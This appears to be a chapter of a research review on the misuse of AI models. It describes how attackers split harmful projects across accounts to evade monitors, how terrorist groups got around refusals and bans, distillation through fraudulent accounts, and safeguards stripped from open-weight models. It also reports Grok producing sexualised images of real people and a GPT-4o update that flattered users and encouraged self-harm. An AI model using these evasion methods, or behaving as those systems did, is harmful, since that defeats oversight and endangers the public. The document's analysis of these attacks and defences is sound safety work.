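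Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn according to WDBO, acknowledges that the cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers should therefore be compared with evidence about ordinary criminals. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* describes a study in which three British universities examined more than 100 million posts on underground forums and found that most offenders lacked the skills and resources to use AI effectively. Both findings could be true if a few capable people gain a great deal from AI while most gain little. The study may also have missed the most capable criminals, who have reasons not to discuss their methods.

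The abuse described in OpenAI's reports has been less autonomous. According to The Stack, its October 2025 report included attackers who used its models to build basic tools for controlling infected computers, at a low to middling level of sophistication. OpenAI might never have learned that the covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister had apparently gone ahead if the user had taken the status report to another company's model.

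### What former Boko Haram members described

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found AI abuse through 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's main factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. Earlier evidence on terrorists' use of AI had come largely from material visible online, such as propaganda, so it was likely to miss what fighters did in their camps.

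The former members said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking for help with explosives, weapon repairs and attack plans, and afterwards asking what had gone wrong. Both factions had set up special units to run the accounts and pay for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters passed their questions to these units or to commanders, who sent back the answers, so a company might see only a few paying customers when a whole organisation was using its model.

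Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, in one case bringing together about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The training covered writing prompts and getting around refusals. Members could ask the trainers for help when a chatbot refused, and switch accounts when a company blocked one. The companies' monitoring therefore seems to have caught some of the accounts without stopping the group, even though each ban might be counted as a success in a threat report.

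These interviews have different weaknesses from company reports. Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and Juelich could not compare their accounts with the chatbots' logs. Interviews with 27 people also can't show how common the practice is among armed groups. But she had been working on the group for almost a decade, which helped her win people's trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Her wording is also cautious. ADF Magazine quotes her as writing that users got around "some safeguards".

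Juelich did not measure uplift or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. One man said a chatbot's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another credited AI with teaching them to send 20 fighters where they had once sent 200 and lost 60. The group might have learned either lesson from an experienced trainer, and the foreign operatives were already in its camps. The study did not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards.

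Even with these limits, the interviews show a gap in what companies look for. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI laboratories focus on catastrophic weapons, cyberattacks and models that act against their developers' wishes, and pay too little attention to terrorists. The Boko Haram members mostly wanted help with conventional weapons and tactics. Juelich wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. Bounty hunters, by contrast, usually work alone and stop when the contest ends.

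## Harmful projects split across requests, accounts and models

The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 relied partly on decomposition, splitting its attacks into parts that each looked harmless. A safeguard that judges each request alone lets such parts through. Making its classifier more accurate would not fix this, because other people send the same requests for legitimate reasons.

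*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this kind of attack. The service refuses the whole project if asked for it directly. The attacker has a weaker model that can't complete the project but can divide it into parts. The service will answer each part on its own, and the answers together are enough to finish the project.

A service can respond by keeping a record of what each user has asked. If one account has already received three parts of a four-part project, the service can refuse the fourth. But an attacker can request each part from a different account and combine the answers on a private computer. The service then has four histories, each containing one harmless question. If it merges the histories of accounts that seem related, it will sometimes combine strangers' requests and mistake them for parts of a single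 project.

### Searching across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each conversation for suspicion. The system then converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar conversations from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few conversations reach this last step, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

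Brown and colleagues had a weaker open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, divide hacking exercises among copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which saw a whole exercise. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them with this help. The attack could take more than twice as many steps as earlier kinds of attack before an ordinary monitor detected it.

When benign conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing 2% to 3% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar refusal rate. At 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and both refused 1.47% of benign conversations. These figures count an attack as caught once the monitor refuses any request in it, even if the attacker has already received some of the answers.

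Real services have far more benign traffic than this, and Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. A refusal rate of 1.47% is also about 30 times the rate Anthropic measured for its newest classifiers on live traffic.

Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that rewording requests could scatter the parts of one attack among different groups and delay the review, so Brown and colleagues revised the grouping. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks better than they had expected, because attackers reused variations of the same one from several accounts. It detected both kinds of misuse by finding requests that resembled each other more than they resembled ordinary work.

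### What an ideal defender could do

Sun and colleagues model a case without that clue. Ordinary users ask for exactly the same parts as the attacker, and the attacker can open new accounts that the service cannot link to the old ones.

They then imagined an ideal defender with unlimited computing power. It sees every past request, knows which accounts the service can link, and can tell which part of which harmful project each answer would supply. The only thing it doesn't know is who will combine the answers. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a three-part project. The service's records would be identical whether the accounts belonged to three strangers or to one person, so even the ideal defender has to treat the two cases alike.

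To stop a project, this defender must therefore block one of its parts for everyone who asks. The cheapest choice is the part that the fewest other people want. If 20 ordinary users want it for every attacker, blocking it every time stops the project and wrongly refuses 20 people. Blocking it half the time, at random, stops half of the attacks and refuses 10 people on average. For an attacker who gets one attempt at each part, Sun and colleagues prove that no defender can do better than this:

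attack success rate = 1 − B/D

Here B is the number of legitimate requests the defender is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every project. Once B reaches D, no attack succeeds.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset to apply the formula. It contains 91 small hacking-related programming tasks that commercial models refuse, the 365 parts needed to complete them, and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same parts. Stopping every task would require blocking 1,998 of the legitimate requests, or 17.5%. If the service blocks no more than 1% of legitimate requests, 94% of attacks still succeed.

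Defence is much easier when ordinary users keep returning through accounts the service recognises and the attacker uses new ones, because the defender can block unfamiliar accounts that ask for a sensitive part. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack while blocking 0.8% of legitimate requests. Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random arrangements in which some ordinary users shared a recognisable history. The median attack success rate in these was 80% when 1% of legitimate requests were blocked.

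A separate test compared defenders that could all identify the parts perfectly but had different information about the people asking. The attacker used a new account for every request.

| What the defender tracks | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate requests for the same parts that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts supplied to all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Parts supplied to each account separately | 100% | 0% |
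| Parts supplied to each person, across all their accounts | 0% | 0% |

The third defender is hypothetical, because no service can see who combines answers elsewhere. But the comparison shows that better recognition of dangerous material would not solve the problem, since all three defenders recognise it perfectly.

### What retries change

An attacker can reword a blocked request and send it again from a new account. If each attempt to get one part of a project has a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), 60 independent attempts give about a 95% chance of getting that part (1 − 0.95^60). Projects in the dataset need four parts on average, and 60 attempts at each part give about an 83% chance of getting all four. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 85 attempts per part.

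Attackers can improve these odds by learning what gets through. In one simulation, a learning program that saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded in 99.4% of attacks in the median case, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach. The defender gets no comparable feedback, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or a student.

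Repeated attempts help only if each one has a fresh chance. If the service never supplies a certain part, however the request is worded, the sixtieth attempt fails like the first. But the service must then refuse everyone else who wants that part, and those people will also try again. If each of them tries 16 times, one refused user produces 16 blocked requests. A service that has to keep blocked requests below 1% can therefore refuse only about a sixteenth as many people as before, and it stops about a sixteenth as many attacks. Sun and colleagues express this as:

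attack success rate = 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))

β is the share of legitimate requests that the service blocks, R is the number of attempts each person makes, and d is the share of legitimate users it would have to refuse in order to stop every attack. In one of their simulations d was 5.06%. With β at 1%, attack success is 80.2% after one attempt and 98.75% after 16. It approaches 100% as R grows.

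This result depends on counting blocked requests. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts each legitimate user once, and only if all of that user's attempts fail. In that version, refusing 1% of legitimate users stops the same 20% of attacks however many times people retry. This count is arguably fairer, because a customer who is refused 16 times while seeking one answer has lost only one answer. It weakens the conclusion but doesn't reverse it, since attackers still succeed 80% of the time.

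The working defences that Sun and colleagues tested did worse than the ideal one. Each defence could block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On kinds of task new to the defences, with about 12 legitimate requests for every attack request, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. With one legitimate request for every attack request, the best defence held attack success to 40% at the first attempt, but 84% of attacks had succeeded by the fifth. In another test, designed to be easy for the defender, one defence stopped every attack at the first attempt and almost none at the second.

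One of the defences, adapted from Brown and colleagues' monitor, blocked nothing at the setting these limits required. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web tasks, and all the refusal rates they reported were above 1%. Which test is more realistic depends on how many ordinary users want the same things as attackers, and no public data can settle that.

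### The assumptions behind the result

The 1% limit applies only to people who ask for the same parts as an attacker, and they may be a small share of all users. If one legitimate request in 1,000 is for such a part, blocking 17.5% of them would affect 0.0175% of legitimate traffic, less than the 0.05% that Anthropic's newest classifiers refused. A company might well accept this, although the refusals would fall mainly on security staff and scientists. The company would also need a list of every harmful project and its parts. The ideal defender's list is fixed, but a real list would keep growing, and more and more ordinary requests would match something on it.

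The model also assumes that attackers can split their projects successfully. Sun and colleagues began their main selection with 491 tasks and kept only 262, because in the others the answers didn't work or didn't fit together. These were programming tasks with automatic tests, so failures were immediately obvious. Someone assembling laboratory instructions from separate answers would have no such test and might not notice that two answers were incompatible.

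The formulas assume that new accounts are free. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a four-part project takes 80 requests on average. If each request needed a new account, and an account cost $50 in identity documents and payment cards (again an invented figure), the attacker would spend about $4,000, compared with almost nothing if accounts were free. Sun and colleagues list reliable identity checks, payment, reputation and rate limits among the measures to which their result does not apply. These measures either help the service link accounts or make each new one expensive. They also make the service harder to use for people who lack documents or want privacy, and attackers can weaken them by using stolen or resold accounts.

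Other measures limit what someone can do with the answers. For example, a service can run code only in its own sealed environment or reserve some tools for approved users. The result also applies to output filters that work only from the requests and the model's answers, because an answer doesn't show what its reader will do with it.

If the parts of a project go to different companies, even a perfect record of one company's accounts will miss some of them. Companies would have to share signals about suspicious users, but Sun and colleagues' model doesn't include this because it covers a single service. Sharing would help most when companies can recognise the same person, so it depends on the same identity information.

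### Training an open model on harmless answers

An attacker who combines models in this way needs the stronger one throughout the project, unless they train the weaker model on the stronger one's answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model could make it more dangerous. They used open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed, and eight tasks about producing and handling chemical weapons.

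They trained these models on harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then measured how much of the gap to Claude's own performance, without safeguards, each one had closed:

share of the gap recovered = (trained model − original open model) / (Claude − original open model)

After training on Claude's answers, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap between its original score and Claude's, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. If the original model scored 1 and Claude scored 3, for example, a trained model that recovered 39% of the gap would score 1.78. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open models' own answers helped little or made the models worse, so most of the gain came from Claude's answers.

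With answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though this figure doesn't show how close it came to Claude 4 Opus. The result shows that an open model can become more dangerous after its release, without any change by its developer, when another company releases a better model. Kaunismaa and colleagues found the same pattern with successive models from OpenAI.

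Training on answers about chemical weapons recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on a comparable set of harmless chemistry answers recovered 33.7%, so safeguards reduced the gain by about a third. But training on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus helped more than training on harmful ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the stronger model's added capability outweighed this protection.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a demonstration system protected by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions they first used. They still collected enough other harmless answers to recover 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% recovered with answers from a similar model without the classifiers.

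Training on more distant sciences helped much less. A company could therefore focus its restrictions on subjects close to the dangerous one, but for chemical weapons these include chemistry that students and manufacturers need every day. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting users of some scientific capabilities, and testing open models before release in a way that accounts for future improvements in other companies' models. They consider neither measure a complete solution.

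The experiment scored written instructions that nobody tested in a laboratory. A language model compared the answers with reference answers, and its rankings matched those of chemical weapons experts in 88% of pairs. However, it detected only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. A single wrong solvent can ruin a synthesis, so recovering 39% of the gap in scores doesn't mean recovering 39% of the ability to make a weapon. The older checklist method, which Anthropic used in its first bounty, detected only 10.5% of the planted mistakes, so some of the answers that passed in that bounty may have been useless in practice.

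### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

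| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Account data and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

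The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach. Most of the individual requests would also have looked ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms.

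The accounts often came from resellers that offer access to Claude and other models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected its campaign. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

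Such campaigns are much easier to find than a small harmful project. Even DeepSeek's, the smallest of the three, involved over 150,000 exchanges, while the invented four-part project needs about 80. The companies' accounts also had shared payment methods and other links that a careful attacker with a handful of accounts could avoid. Anthropic's success in finding them is therefore weak evidence that it could find a weapons project split in the same way.

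Anthropic argues that copied models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but its report includes no test of this. Kaunismaa and colleagues found evidence that dangerous skills can pass from one model to another through harmless answers, but they started with models that no longer refused requests, so they didn't test what happens to safeguards. Anthropic also has an interest in making this argument, because it competes with the accused companies and uses the campaigns in its report to argue for American controls on chip exports.

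In response, Anthropic built classifiers for this kind of traffic and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the categories people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It published no figures on how well these measures work.

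Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic told two US senators in June that Alibaba had run a larger campaign. Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day. If the allegation is accurate, the measures announced in February had not made large-scale copying impractical.

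### Replies and later accusations

When TechInformed reported on Anthropic's February accusations, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to them publicly or to journalists. Their silence doesn't confirm the accusations, which Anthropic based on account data that outsiders can't check.

The Chinese government responded to a later accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released on 16 July 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. He described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between several routes to American models to avoid detection, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a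 notable share of its answers. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because a model can learn to do this from Claude's answers on public websites.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis. It also claimed that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain their quality. That argument is weak if MiniMax did switch to a new Claude model within a day. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that independent researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence about K3.

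OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum since April, according to The Insider. This lets them link accounts across companies, at least for copying. Linking the accounts of people who split weapons projects would be harder, because each company would have to recognise a single harmless-looking question as worth sharing.

In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing Kimi users' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's own, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic found nearly 300,000 such questions in one case and 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most linked to Singapore and Japan. It concluded that Moonshot also used the answers to train Kimi. If Moonshot did pass on its users' questions, they came from real people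 with ordinary purposes, and a classifier that read only their wording could not have distinguished them from questions sent by Anthropic's own customers.

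## Grok's image editing and safeguards that covered only some products

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, men and children into sexualised images. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, offered Grok inside the social network X and as a separate service with its own app. Many users openly asked Grok for what they wanted, whereas attackers in the earlier cases had to disguise their aims, split up their projects or search for a jailbreak. The companies' first limits covered only some users and products.

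### An edit button for anyone's photograph

Grok gained an "edit image" button shortly before Christmas, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, though an article on Newswav gives the launch date as 29 December. The button worked on any image on X, so users didn't need their own copy of a photograph or the subject's permission. Users could also ask Grok's public account to change a picture, and the account would post the result publicly. Mathrubhumi reported that a short instruction in plain words was enough.

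Image generation with Grok surged about a week after the button appeared. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January, Grok made more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Musk also reposted images of other people in bikinis, including Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

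### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled up:

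12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, sampling error would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH used AI to help classify the images, and it counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, along with people in sexual positions. An image also doesn't show whether the person in it was real or had agreed to it. The 3 million is therefore not a count of victims or of illegal images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) overstates the evidence by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is the middle of a range and depends on how old the people in the images looked.

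The Decoder also reports a lower count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, but this includes only images of women. Newswav puts CCDH's figure for women at almost 2 million, so the two figures are close.

A separate study by Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. That is about four times the share CCDH found for children, perhaps partly because Bouchaud's figure includes 18-year-olds. Bouchaud also found more than 350 public figures in the images, about a third of them political.

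### One restriction at a time

X first removed the media tab from Grok's account, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. This made the images harder to browse, but Grok could still make them.

On 9 January X restricted the editing feature to paying users, who could still make the same images as before. Some people will have stopped when they had to pay, and payment details may help a company trace an abuser.

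On 14 January, X added technical limits to stop Grok from undressing people in images. This was the first restriction on the content of the images and, as X described it, also applied to subscribers. But Engadget reported that the separate Grok app continued to undress real people after the change. A user whose request was refused on X could try the same photograph in the app.

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, says that around the time it opened its investigation in January, xAI also blocked the separate service from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom gives no exact date. Either the app's limits came later than those on X, or they did not work well at first.

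Reuters then found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the people pictured had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Hosting is a separate problem because limiting new edits does not remove existing images.

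Some restrictions applied only in certain countries. Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. SpaceXAI later stopped people with UK internet addresses from using the separate service's image generator to make, view or share pornography. It also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Because these limits depend on where the user is, or appears to be, they can't stop someone in another country from misusing a photograph of a person in the UK.

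| When | Restriction | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Media tab removed | Grok's account on X | Making and posting images |
| 9 January | Editing for paying users only | X | The same edits, for subscribers |
| 14 January | Technical limits on undressing people | X | The separate app, according to press reports |
| January, exact date unpublished | No real people in revealing clothes | Separate Grok service | Images already made |
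| By October | No pornographic images | Separate Grok service, UK addresses only | Users in other countries |

### Why nobody needed a jailbreak

GAO's investigators got help with attack plans partly by hiding what the plans were for. Reuters reporters, by contrast, gave Grok information that should have made it refuse, but it made the images anyway. The request to undress someone was explicit, so a classifier wouldn't have needed to decode anything or guess at the user's intentions. A second check could have examined the finished image before Grok posted it.

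The misuse was also easy to detect, because Grok's account published its results on X, where journalists, researchers and the people in the pictures could see them. The companies had less excuse for missing it than Anthropic had for missing a few accounts that looked like they belonged to busy programmers.

They could also filter requests. X imposed its first limit on the content of edits two weeks after Musk's post, and by July SpaceXAI was blocking most of FAR.AI's plain requests about biological weapons. But they had not decided to block these edits everywhere people could reach the image generator.

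How many products a safeguard protects depends on where the company puts it. Refusal training is part of the model, so it applies in every product that uses the model. A filter attached to one product protects only that product, though engineers can add it quickly and adjust it to local law. If abusive requests were split evenly among three products, and only one had a filter that stopped 99% of the abusive requests it received, the filter would stop 33% of the total. That share would fall as people learned to avoid the filtered product.

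Users' skill can't explain the misuse in the first two weeks. Some later users may have needed more skill, because once X had limits in place, people had a reason to look for wording that got around them. Nobody has published a count of how often that happened.

### Carelessness or profit

X publicly held users responsible for illegal content they asked Grok to make. Its safety account said in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X also said it removed illegal content, suspended offending accounts and cooperated with the authorities. Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship.

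Users who made illegal images were to blame, but suspending their accounts doesn't take back images that are already public. X's position also leaves out that the company's own chatbot made the images and its own account posted them, whereas an ordinary social network only hosts what users upload.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's legal duties, argues that the guardrails were missing on purpose, for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value". According to internal documents she cites, reported by the *Washington Post*, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year, or 28 to 42 million for each person on the team. Headcount is a crude measure because most safeguards are automatic, but a team that small would struggle to test a new image editor before launch. She also cites a lawsuit alleging that the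 company omitted industry-standard guardrails.

The images brought X attention. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement had surged over four days to the highest level in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a report in *Le Monde* that Vergnolle cites.

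Bier's announcement shows that X benefited from the traffic, but not that it planned to. Three days later, X gave up some of that traffic by shutting out free users. X could have launched the button without filters and reacted slowly either because it wanted to profit from the images or because it gave safety little thought. Musk's posts count against the second explanation, because he was promoting this use of Grok while complaints were growing. Even so, the public evidence for neglect is much stronger than the evidence for a deliberate plan.

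### Ofcom's case and the gap in UK law

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its limits on image editing, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The UK's data protection regulator and California also opened inquiries.

Ofcom's investigation covers X but not the separate Grok service. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornographic material. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images inside the separate service. The law therefore had much the same gap as the safeguards. Ofcom did persuade the company to restrict the separate service, but those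 restrictions depend on the company's continued cooperation.

As of 14 October, Ofcom had made no provisional findings in its investigation of X, which it had narrowed to X's duties to protect people from illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without deciding whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom finds grounds to think X failed in its remaining duties, it must let X respond to provisional findings before it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

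### The European Commission and the ban on nudification

In January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission's investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. The Commission had still not decided the case in early December.

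The Commission at first doubted that Europe needed a new law. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that existing legislation went far enough, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Parliament disagreed and added a ban through a planned revision of the AI Act. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the work, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen a gap in how the law dealt with deepfakes.

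Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes separate prohibitions on selling systems built to generate such material and on selling systems without reasonable measures to prevent it. The second prohibition fits Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. Because the ban applies to AI systems and not just to large platforms, it should also reach the separate app, which the Digital Services Act and Ofcom cases cover less clearly.

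How the ban applies depends largely on what counts as a reasonable measure. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

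Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help if regulators don't enforce existing ones. Early in the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which gives her some support. One day is too short to judge a ban, but regulators will find it harder to enforce the rules against small sites outside Europe than against X.

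These sites matter because much of the abuse did not involve Grok. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images still online. For others, the researchers found pages in the member's name that linked to nudification tools, or traces in search results. EU law still sets no deadline for removing such images, while new rules in the US and UK give platforms 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues want payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to share responsibility because European regulators often cannot reach the site operators.

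## Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove

X could limit Grok's image editing within days because Grok ran on computers the company controlled. Developers of open-weight models lose that control once they publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Nobody can withdraw those tools, because the people using them have their own copies.

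### What stays with the model

Most safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Only refusal training and the choice of training data affect the weights themselves.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks, monitoring and bans | The developer can review every account | The developer sees nothing |
| Classifiers and probes | They can check every request | The user can leave them out |
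| Refusal training | Part of the weights | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Filtered training data | Part of the weights | Remains, but users can supply the missing information |
| Later repairs | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who install a new version |

Developers can publish classifiers alongside the weights, which helps businesses that want to protect their customers but does not stop a user who wants harmful answers. Developers also cannot undo a mistake once they have released the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

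Jailbreaks also last longer on open-weight models, because a company can block a known jailbreak on its own service but not on existing copies of the model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak people had shared on social media for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Further training can remove most of a model's refusals, and many people share the resulting models. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, which people had altered so that they no longer refuse, compared with about 600 in 2024. Many may be versions of the same model, so the count is better evidence of how easy the practice has become than of how many people misuse the models. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens,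 Reuters, January 2026) reports that researchers found hundreds of open models with their guardrails removed on internet-connected servers.

Some models give dangerous help even when users haven't altered them. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by CTC Sentinel in July 2026, describes a benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism put single questions, without jailbreaks, to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help with preparing terrorism. That figure combines prompts that stated a harmful aim, prompts that gave no aim and prompts that claimed to come from a researcher, so it doesn't show how often models help someone who openly plans an attack.

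### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

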